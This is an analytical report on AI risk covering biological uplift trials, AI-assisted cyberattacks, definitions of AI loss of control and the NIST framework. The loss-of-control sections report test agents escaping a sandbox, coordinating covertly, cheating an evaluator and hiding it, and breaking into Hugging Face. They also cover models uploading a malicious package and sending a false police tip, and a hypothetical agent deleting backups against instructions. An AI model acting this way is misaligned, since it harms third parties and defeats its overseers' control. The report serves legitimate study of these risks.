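Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even school pupils take part in genetic engineering competitions.

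The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. This supports Jia and colleagues. But only about one person in 17 completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory built and stocked for them, and no participant had to join the steps into a complete project. This is serious evidence for the sceptics. The trial did not test their argument about materials, because the researchers supplied the materials.

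People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They already have the basic skills that sceptics regard as the bottleneck, so the need for practical skill is much less reassuring in their case. Hardly any of them want to hurt anyone, but they far outnumber experienced virologists. Neither of the 2025 trials tested this group separately.

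Evidence from real users is scarce and difficult to interpret. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said the work could have supported a biological weapon. But scientists also seek grants for this type of research, known as gain-of-function, and many defend it as preparation for natural outbreaks. A reader could judge from the request how dangerous the work was, but not what the applicant intended.

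### How AI-assisted cyberattacks became an observed harm

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. Few attacks involving AI had been recorded at the time. Criminals used chatbots to write better fraudulent emails, but people still carried out the attacks.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations between December 2025 and August 2026 by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and people with political motives.

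Anthropic measures uplift in these cases by how fast an attacker worked, how many targets he reached and how far into their systems he got. This is a looser use of the word than in the biological trials, because there is no control group and investigators have to infer what the attacker would have managed without AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

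On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that let an AI model plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. Developers first made these programs for security testers, who attack a client's systems with permission. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most frequently used program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

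In Japan, the daily rate of reported breaches by unauthorised access rose at least sevenfold between the spring and October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figure counts all unauthorised access, and nobody has established how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

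### Old weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Ordinary good practice, such as keeping track of passwords and access keys, could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

AI can make attacks more common even if it doesn't make them novel. Suppose that one company in 500 has left an old access key where outsiders can find it. A criminal who needs a day to search each company will spend more than a year, on average, finding one key, and will probably look for easier work. If an AI agent can search a company for £1, a key costs him about £500, and the same weakness becomes worth exploiting. The NCSC similarly says that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. Its head, Richard Horne, made the same argument when he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK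 faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Easier attacks also increase the number of potential attackers. Anthropic argues that elaborate operations no longer require sophisticated skills, and that one person can now pose a threat that would have been impossible a year earlier. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. These claims are compatible, since an expert team may gain mostly speed, while a beginner gains the use of methods that experts have had for years.

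Defenders use the same abilities. A program's owner can use an AI model to find flaws and then repair them. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

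However, if the share stays steady while the total grows, attackers exploit more flaws. At 1.4%, they would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with British officials' statement in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, though they may have been using different data. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, because one flaw in a popular program can let attackers into thousands of companies.

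Attackers probably have the advantage for now. A software fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many hospitals and local councils run old software that they can't easily update. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Current attack programs are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

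### What an assessor can do with each risk

Cyberattacks happen often enough for an assessor to use ordinary risk management methods. Suppose attackers shut down 10 hospitals a year in a country, at an average cost of £4 million each. The expected loss is £40 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks, the expected loss rises to £80 million, and a £15 million security programme that stops half of them would prevent £40 million in losses. The assessor can also check her estimate against what happens. If attackers still shut down 18 hospitals the following year, the programme is working much less well than she assumed, and she can change it.

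She can't do this for biological weapons, because no attacker is known to have caused a pandemic. Suppose she treats the past 50 years as 50 separate chances, each with the same probability *p*. The chance of 50 years without such a pandemic is then (1 − *p*)^50. If *p* were 6%, that would be about 5%, which is unlikely but not absurd. The record is therefore consistent with any annual probability from almost zero to about 6%. For an attack that would kill a million people, the expected loss could be anything from almost no deaths to 60,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that the probability never changes, and the worry is that AI might change it. Even if a trial showed that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, she couldn't calculate the new risk without knowing the original one.

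Policy on biological risk relies heavily on capability thresholds because assessors can test a model's dangerous abilities even when they can't estimate the harm those abilities would cause. They can then require safeguards once the abilities pass a set level, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Waiting for incidents would be a much worse method than it is for cyberattacks, because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. But a threshold doesn't measure how much a safeguard is worth, so the easiest measures to defend are those that would be useful even if no terrorist ever used AI. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production, for example, would also help in a natural pandemic.

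The two risks also call for different kinds of tolerance. A bank can decide how much it is prepared to lose to hackers each year and insure itself against the rest. No government has set a tolerable number of engineered pandemics, and few people would accept one above zero. But reducing the risk to zero would require forbidding a great deal of medical research, so governments accept some biological risk, usually without stating how much.

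The contrast with biology is weaker for the largest cyberattacks. Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). An assessor could learn little from years of data on cyberattacks on hospitals about the probability of an attack that left a city without electricity for a month. With few past cases to count and a very large possible loss, she would have to rely on tests of what the models can do, as she does for biology.

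## Loss of control

A cyberattack or a biological attack normally needs a person who wants to do harm, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. Officials discuss such events as "loss of control", which can mean anything from a single act against instructions to the permanent end of human oversight, so whether it has already happened depends on which meaning they use.

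### Three official definitions

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its data storage bill without deleting any backups. The agent deletes the backups anyway. An engineer notices, switches the agent off and restores the files from another copy.

The company has probably had a control incident under the American definition. NIST, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. One act is enough, even if the engineer reverses it a minute later. The policy can also be implicit, so the deletion could count even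 if nobody had mentioned backups.

The UN's scientific panel defines loss of control more strictly in its September 2026 brief, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The engineer stopped the agent at the first attempt, so one deletion hardly qualifies. If the agent kept deleting files after every new instruction, the company could no longer reliably direct it but could still switch it off. The wording leaves it unclear whether losing one of these three abilities is enough.

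The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has the narrowest definition of loss of control. It requires that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A stolen model that the thieves control therefore does not qualify. The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

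| Case | Safety report | UN panel | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes backups once, and an engineer stops it | No | No | Yes, if the deletion is significant |
| Agents break their limits for weeks before staff manage to stop them | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent obeys an instruction that a criminal hid on a web page | No | Only if the operator can't reliably prevent it | No |
| An agent copies itself around the world, unasked, and nobody can remove it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
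| A government hands AI so many decisions that it can't take them back, though no system breaks a rule | Arguably | Arguably | No |

The American definition misses the last case because no agent acts without instructions. People hand over decisions because they trust AI systems or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee. The 2025 safety report called this passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes such gradual disempowerment among the field's concerns, alongside an AI system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach.

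The 2026 safety report's definition of loss of control excludes lesser incidents that could serve as warnings. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because people planning for catastrophes need to set such incidents aside. But a regulator who waited for a case that met the definition would be too late to do much. The American definition is too broad, because it puts a deleted backup and a worldwide escape in the same category. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner calls loss of control "poorly defined to date". A chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions technically counts as loss of control.

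Grading incidents would help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that grades them by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. Slight, brief events are "deviations", severe but stoppable ones are "bounded" loss of control, and severe, lasting ones are "strict" loss of control. The American agencies leave severity scores to future work.

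A more basic problem, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), is that much of the literature never explains what control is and often leaves unclear whose control is at stake. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view and ask whether it can still predict and steer its system, but a company attacked by someone else's agents never had control of them.

### The UN panel's three conditions

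Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says researchers have long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal is misaligned, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so.

A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what people intended. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and an agent can learn to earn the reward without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If training rewarded the storage agent only for lower bills, it may have learned to treat the ban on deleting backups as an obstacle. The agent also had to be able to find the backups and work out how to delete them. And it needed an environment that let it delete them, perhaps because an administrator had given it more access than the job required.

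Removing any one condition would have saved the backups, and access was the easiest to remove. But the conditions affect one another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* warns that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. An environment that was secure for last year's agent may therefore not be secure for a more capable one.

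Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests, and agents try to break out of the test environment in 1% of them. If the barriers stop 99.9% of these 1,000 attempts, one succeeds. If the same barriers stop only 99% of a more capable model's attempts, ten succeed, even though the model tries no more often.

The misaligned goal is the most disputed condition because nobody can observe it directly. Investigators can check what an agent was able to do and what access it had, but they have to infer its goal from its actions and the text it wrote while working.

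### The 2026 break-ins

According to IAPS's policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities, and ran them in a sandbox, a test environment with tightly restricted access to other systems.

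Between May and July the agents got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel found that no human directed the individual steps. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

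The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face, the target, hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had notified law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

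Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or more than two a minute. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's code. The datasets appeared to be related to the test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped, but the agents may still have read other data. The agents also entered the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

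OpenAI responded by watching its agents' actions and written reasoning more closely and by letting outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They described a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The investigation answered a limited set of questions and did not look for every root cause, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out.

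Other companies soon disclosed similar cases. Anthropic reported four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behaviour, but still judged it misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

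Incidents can also happen without hacking. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, *Fortune* reported in October. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police objected more to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident.

Parekh (2026) reports in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. The number of episodes is hard to interpret without a severity scale, since an episode may be far less serious than a break-in.

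### One break-in under four labels

For Hugging Face, the event was a cyberattack. An intruder entered its systems without permission and obtained credentials and customer data. Calling it a cyberattack brings in the police and may require the victim to notify its customers or a data protection authority. The term is less useful for finding a culprit, because the main US computer-crime law punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The term also fits badly with risk lists, such as the safety report's, that class cyberattacks as malicious use, although the report would presumably class a break-in that no person wanted as a malfunction.

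Of the four labels, "security lapse" has the strongest public evidence. People at OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards, relied on a sandbox that didn't hold, and let the test continue after an alert. When there is a security lapse, courts can decide whether the company took reasonable care and make it pay for the damage if it didn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies with unreasonably poor security.

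The break-in also fits the safety report's idea of a malfunction, because the agents acted in ways nobody intended. The developer would then have to find what in the training produced the behaviour and correct it. But product-safety regulators mostly deal with goods on the market, and these models were under test. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* argues that almost no law covers the stage of AI development at which the incident took place.

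The incident fits the American definition of loss of control well, because several agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and got past the operator's security measures. It doesn't meet the safety report's definition, because people stopped the agents and nothing suggests that stopping them was extremely costly. The UN panel describes the incident as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control.

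| Label | Who becomes involved | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Police, data protection authorities | A criminal investigation; notice to people whose data leaked |
| Security lapse | Courts, consumer protection regulators | Reasonable care; payment for damage |
| Malfunction | The developer; product-safety regulators after release | Diagnosis and repair of the model |
| Loss of control | AI safety institutes, cyber agencies, the EU's AI Office | Risk assessment, incident reports, proof of containment |

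All four labels can be true at once, so a risk list that allows only one causes problems. If a government files the case only under cyberattacks, it may tell companies to improve their defenses and never ask how OpenAI trains its agents. If it files the case only under loss of control, it may study the agents' reasoning and overlook the alert in June. The MIT repository avoids this problem better because it records who acted and at what stage separately from the kind of harm. In this case, an AI system acted before deployment, and the harm was to security.

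### Ordinary failure or early warning?

The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue". In his view, it cheated to do what it was asked to do. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects to the word "rogue", calling it a human metaphor that obscures the real issues.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make this criticism in the most detail in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model, and companies benefit when people take a failure of oversight as proof of a model's power. They also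 object that the panel reads the agents' written reasoning as if a human mind had produced it. The panel warns that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are only shorthand, but later writes that agents "willingly" risked their reward for the good of the group.

The agents got past restrictions and concealed cheating, which is evidence of misalignment whatever went on inside them. This evidence doesn't depend on the text in which an agent mentions a "sacrifice", which is weak evidence of a motive. OpenAI was responsible, but the model could also be at fault. If an engineer designs a bridge badly, she is liable, but the bridge is also defective and someone still has to find the defect.

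Tucker and colleagues would rather rely on liability, because governments can enforce it without settling the argument about catastrophe. That is a good reason in cases like this break-in, but a weaker one for the largest harms. The panel notes that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover, and a company that can't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) accepts much of the ordinary explanation, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a better sandbox would address only one of the three conditions. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*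 (Sabin, 2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The Anthropic cases lend this view some support, because the same kind of behaviour appeared at a second company with a different security mistake.

Experiments support more cautious conclusions. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

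| Judgement | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, agency, learning the wrong goal |
| Speculative, because two studies conflict | Copying itself without help |
| Weakly implausible | Awareness of its own situation |

Overall, the review rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. None of the studies did well on realism, and all covered models from mid-2025 or earlier. The review probably contains too many striking results, because null results attract less attention.

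The 2026 incidents partly address the lack of realism, since the agents reached real companies over a real network. They are good evidence that agents can act this way outside an artificial scenario, but much weaker evidence that people would fail to stop the agents. Because the incidents weren't experiments, they can't show how often such behaviour occurs or which part of the training causes it.

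In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". The events of that summer did not contradict this under their definition of loss of control. In October, METR reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

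METR's reasoning is less reassuring than its conclusion, because if the risk is low only because models aren't yet capable enough, the margin of safety shrinks with each better model, whereas a risk kept low by a working safeguard can stay low as models improve. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Companies across the industry locked down their test environments after the summer, but Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

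### From a general worry to incident response

In 2023, loss of control was mostly a warning about future systems. A short consensus paper, *Managing AI Risks* (2023), listed "irreversible loss of human control" alongside malicious use and large-scale social harm. About a week later, the governments at Bletchley Park included "issues of control" in their declaration. Neither text included instructions for engineers on how to respond if an agent escaped.

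Researchers then began to treat loss of control as a matter for emergency planning. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* called for response protocols and pointed to early signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology developed a warning scale from 0 to 5. On 1 July 2026, a week before the main attack on Hugging Face, the UN panel wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported.

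The US agencies' October document turned this into ten voluntary practices in five stages:

1. Prepare: build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
2. Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
3. Respond: preserve the evidence, and shut the activity down.
4. Recover: test and strengthen the containment before restarting the agents.
5. Report: work with the people affected, notify the government and inform the public.

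Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. The main difference is that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies therefore tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the environment meant to contain them. They also include harm outside computing, such as unauthorised payments, misuse of physical machinery or messages to outsiders, which could include a false tip to the police.

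If OpenAI had followed such practices in June, staff would have had written criteria for judging the alert's severity and a written policy on when to stop the agents. They might still have misjudged the alert, but the response would have depended less on one decision by whoever was on call. Hugging Face might also have learned sooner who had attacked it.

The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. Aviation regulators collect such reports because crashes alone are too rare to learn enough from. AI developers could do the same, and the panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. But companies may be reluctant to report embarrassing failures when nothing obliges them to. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government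 itself to examine the systemic failures, with a view to regulating.

Incident reports would let an assessor treat small losses of control, but not a permanent one, much as she treats cyberattacks on hospitals. Nobody knows how many near-misses to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two are regularly related, and the panel gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe case. The fourth stage of the American practices also depends on the operator having regained control. In cases that meet the safety report's definition, only the preparation and early detection would help much.

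## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023 NIST, the US standards agency that helped to write the practices on control incidents, published version 1.0 of its much broader and better-known AI Risk Management Framework. The framework explains how any organisation can find and handle the risks of an AI system. Version 1.0 has no list of dangers such as cyberattacks or weapons, but NIST added one in 2024. A new administration then told the agency to drop some subjects and test for others.

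### Legal origin and definition of risk

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, according to notes in the U.S. Code. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. NIST develops measurements and standards but can't fine a company for ignoring them.

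NIST defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences, good or bad. Harm can affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. NIST also warns that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low.

### Seven traits of trustworthy AI

Suppose a hospital wants a triage chatbot for its website. Patients would describe their symptoms, and the chatbot would tell them to come to the emergency department, book an appointment or rest at home. The hospital would build it on a general-purpose model rented from a vendor. NIST names seven traits that such a system should have:

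| Trait | What it could mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It gives the right advice, including in winter, when many more patients have flu |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger patients, and staff can switch it off |
| Secure and resilient | Outsiders can't tamper with it, and patients still get help if it crashes |
| Accountable and transparent | Patients know that they are talking to software, and a named manager answers for its mistakes |
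| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can find out how it reached its advice and what the advice means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It collects only the details it needs and keeps them confidential |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It works for patients of different ages, languages and abilities |

The traits can conflict. If the hospital deletes every conversation after a day, it protects patients' privacy, but nobody can later work out why the chatbot told a man with a heart attack to rest. NIST accepts that measurement can reveal a trade-off like this without settling it, because the right choice depends on people's values.

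Most of the newer risk categories are missing from version 1.0. It doesn't mention weapons. Its security section covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data or model theft, and an appendix mentions "security abuses enabled by AI systems" only in passing. NIST recommends that people be able to shut down a system that misbehaves, but it doesn't name the loss of that ability as a risk.

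### A triage chatbot under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which contain 72 recommended outcomes. Govern applies to the whole organisation and the other three to particular systems. An organisation may choose among the outcomes rather than treat them as a checklist. Most would fit in the ISO cycle, but NIST gives much more attention to who is responsible.

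The hospital starts with Govern, before it looks at any particular chatbot. Its senior managers take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Staff keep an inventory of the hospital's AI systems, so that nobody forgets the chatbot when the person who bought it leaves. They also receive training, agree on how to retire a system safely, and plan to keep the nurses' telephone advice line open in case the vendor's model fails.

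Under Map, staff describe what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how people might use it in unintended ways. The hospital intends it for adults, but parents will ask it about their babies. Staff also list signs it can't detect, such as a patient's grey skin or sweating. They then estimate the likelihood and size of each harm and benefit. The hospital expects 50,000 users a year, of whom 1,000 will need emergency care, and the worst likely error is telling one of them to stay at home.

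The hospital also sets its risk tolerance at this stage. Its nurses miss 3% of emergencies on the telephone, so managers decide that the new service may miss no more than 30 of the 1,000. They then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

Under Measure, the hospital tests the chatbot. NIST recommends involving people who did not build the system, so nurses turn old cases into 500 test conversations, all of them real emergencies. The chatbot misses 4%, which is over the limit. NIST suggests that testers may also break results down by group, and here the breakdown is more useful than the average:

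| Patients | Test emergencies | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Limited English | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 500 | 20 | 4% |

Testers also try to make the chatbot reveal other patients' details. They document what they can't measure, such as how many people will delay seeking help because they dislike talking to software.

Under Manage, the hospital decides what to do about the results. Besides the usual ways of treating a risk, it should consider alternatives without AI, such as hiring more nurses. Managers decide to launch the chatbot but connect patients with limited English to a nurse and an interpreter instead. Suppose these patients account for 200 of the 1,000 emergencies. If the nurses miss 3% of those and the chatbot misses 2% of the other 800, the hospital will miss 6 + 16 = 22 emergencies a year, which is within its limit.

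Those 22 missed emergencies are the residual risk, meaning what remains after risk treatment. The hospital records this risk and warns patients that the chatbot can be wrong. It authorizes a named doctor to switch the chatbot off, tells patients about errors that affected them, and repeats the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

The estimate of 22 is uncertain. With only eight misses in 400 tests, the chatbot's true miss rate for fluent speakers could plausibly be as high as 4%. At that rate, it would miss 32 emergencies in that group alone, and the hospital would exceed its limit. NIST recommends measuring this uncertainty but doesn't specify how much is acceptable. The managers could pay for more tests, or launch the chatbot and monitor it closely.

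NIST says that if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. Read literally, this would close both the chatbot and the nurses' telephone line, because sending home a patient with a heart attack is a severe harm. A sensible decision depends on comparing the two. NIST calls for a human baseline, but admits that one is hard to construct.

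### Executive Order 14110 and dual-use models

The hospital's assessment would not show whether the rented model could help someone build a weapon, because patients don't ask a triage chatbot about that. President Biden addressed this question, which concerns the model itself, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023.

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

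- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the model might remove them. The definition covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which NIST's framework, published nine months earlier, had barely mentioned.

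The order gave NIST 270 days to supplement its framework with a document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST also had to prepare guidelines for testing and managing dual-use models. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to continue this work.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST published the companion in July 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile, lists twelve risks and suggests just over 200 actions for dealing with them. A footnote also offers one way to group the risks, using the categories of malfunction, misuse and systemic risk:

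| Risk | What it covers | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently, also called hallucination | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three |
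| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Content that mixes fact and fiction, and disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
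| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and fake intimate images of adults | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data and parts from suppliers that nobody has properly checked | Malfunction |

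The list is much wider than the concerns of 2020, though it still includes privacy and bias. Some of the grouping is odd. For example, a patient who trusts the triage chatbot too much isn't misusing it in the sense of intending harm.

Loss of control is not among the twelve risks. NIST explains that it covered only risks for which evidence already existed and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The omission appears deliberate. NIST derived its three groups partly from the interim International AI Safety Report, which had placed loss of control under malfunctions two months earlier. A footnote also quotes the executive order's definition of a dual-use model but stops before the passage about dangerous abilities, which include evading human control. The closest of the twelve risks is human-AI configuration, since people who rely too much on AI could gradually hand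 over decisions they can't take back.

NIST did not apply its evidence rule evenly. It included CBRN weapons, although it reported that language models had given would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, and its discussion of the risk begins with what AI may do "in the future". It could have listed loss of control with the same caveats. In NIST's defence, researchers had run controlled trials on biological weapons, whereas the evidence on loss of control came mostly from a few demonstrations, such as GPT-4 getting a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. NIST said that later versions might add risks as evidence emerged, and the break-ins of 2026 are such evidence.

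NIST also points out in the profile that calling something a harm assumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. At the hospital, patients with limited English would be worse off with a chatbot that misses 12% of their emergencies, because the nurses miss only 3%. In a remote town with no telephone line and no doctor, the same chatbot might help these patients, even though it would help other people more. Whether the gap between the groups is then a harm depends on the baseline. NIST avoids this difficulty by using examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI at all.

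### Draft guidance on misuse

The profile is for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. NIST wrote separate guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), mainly for developers of the most capable models. The US AI Safety Institute issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

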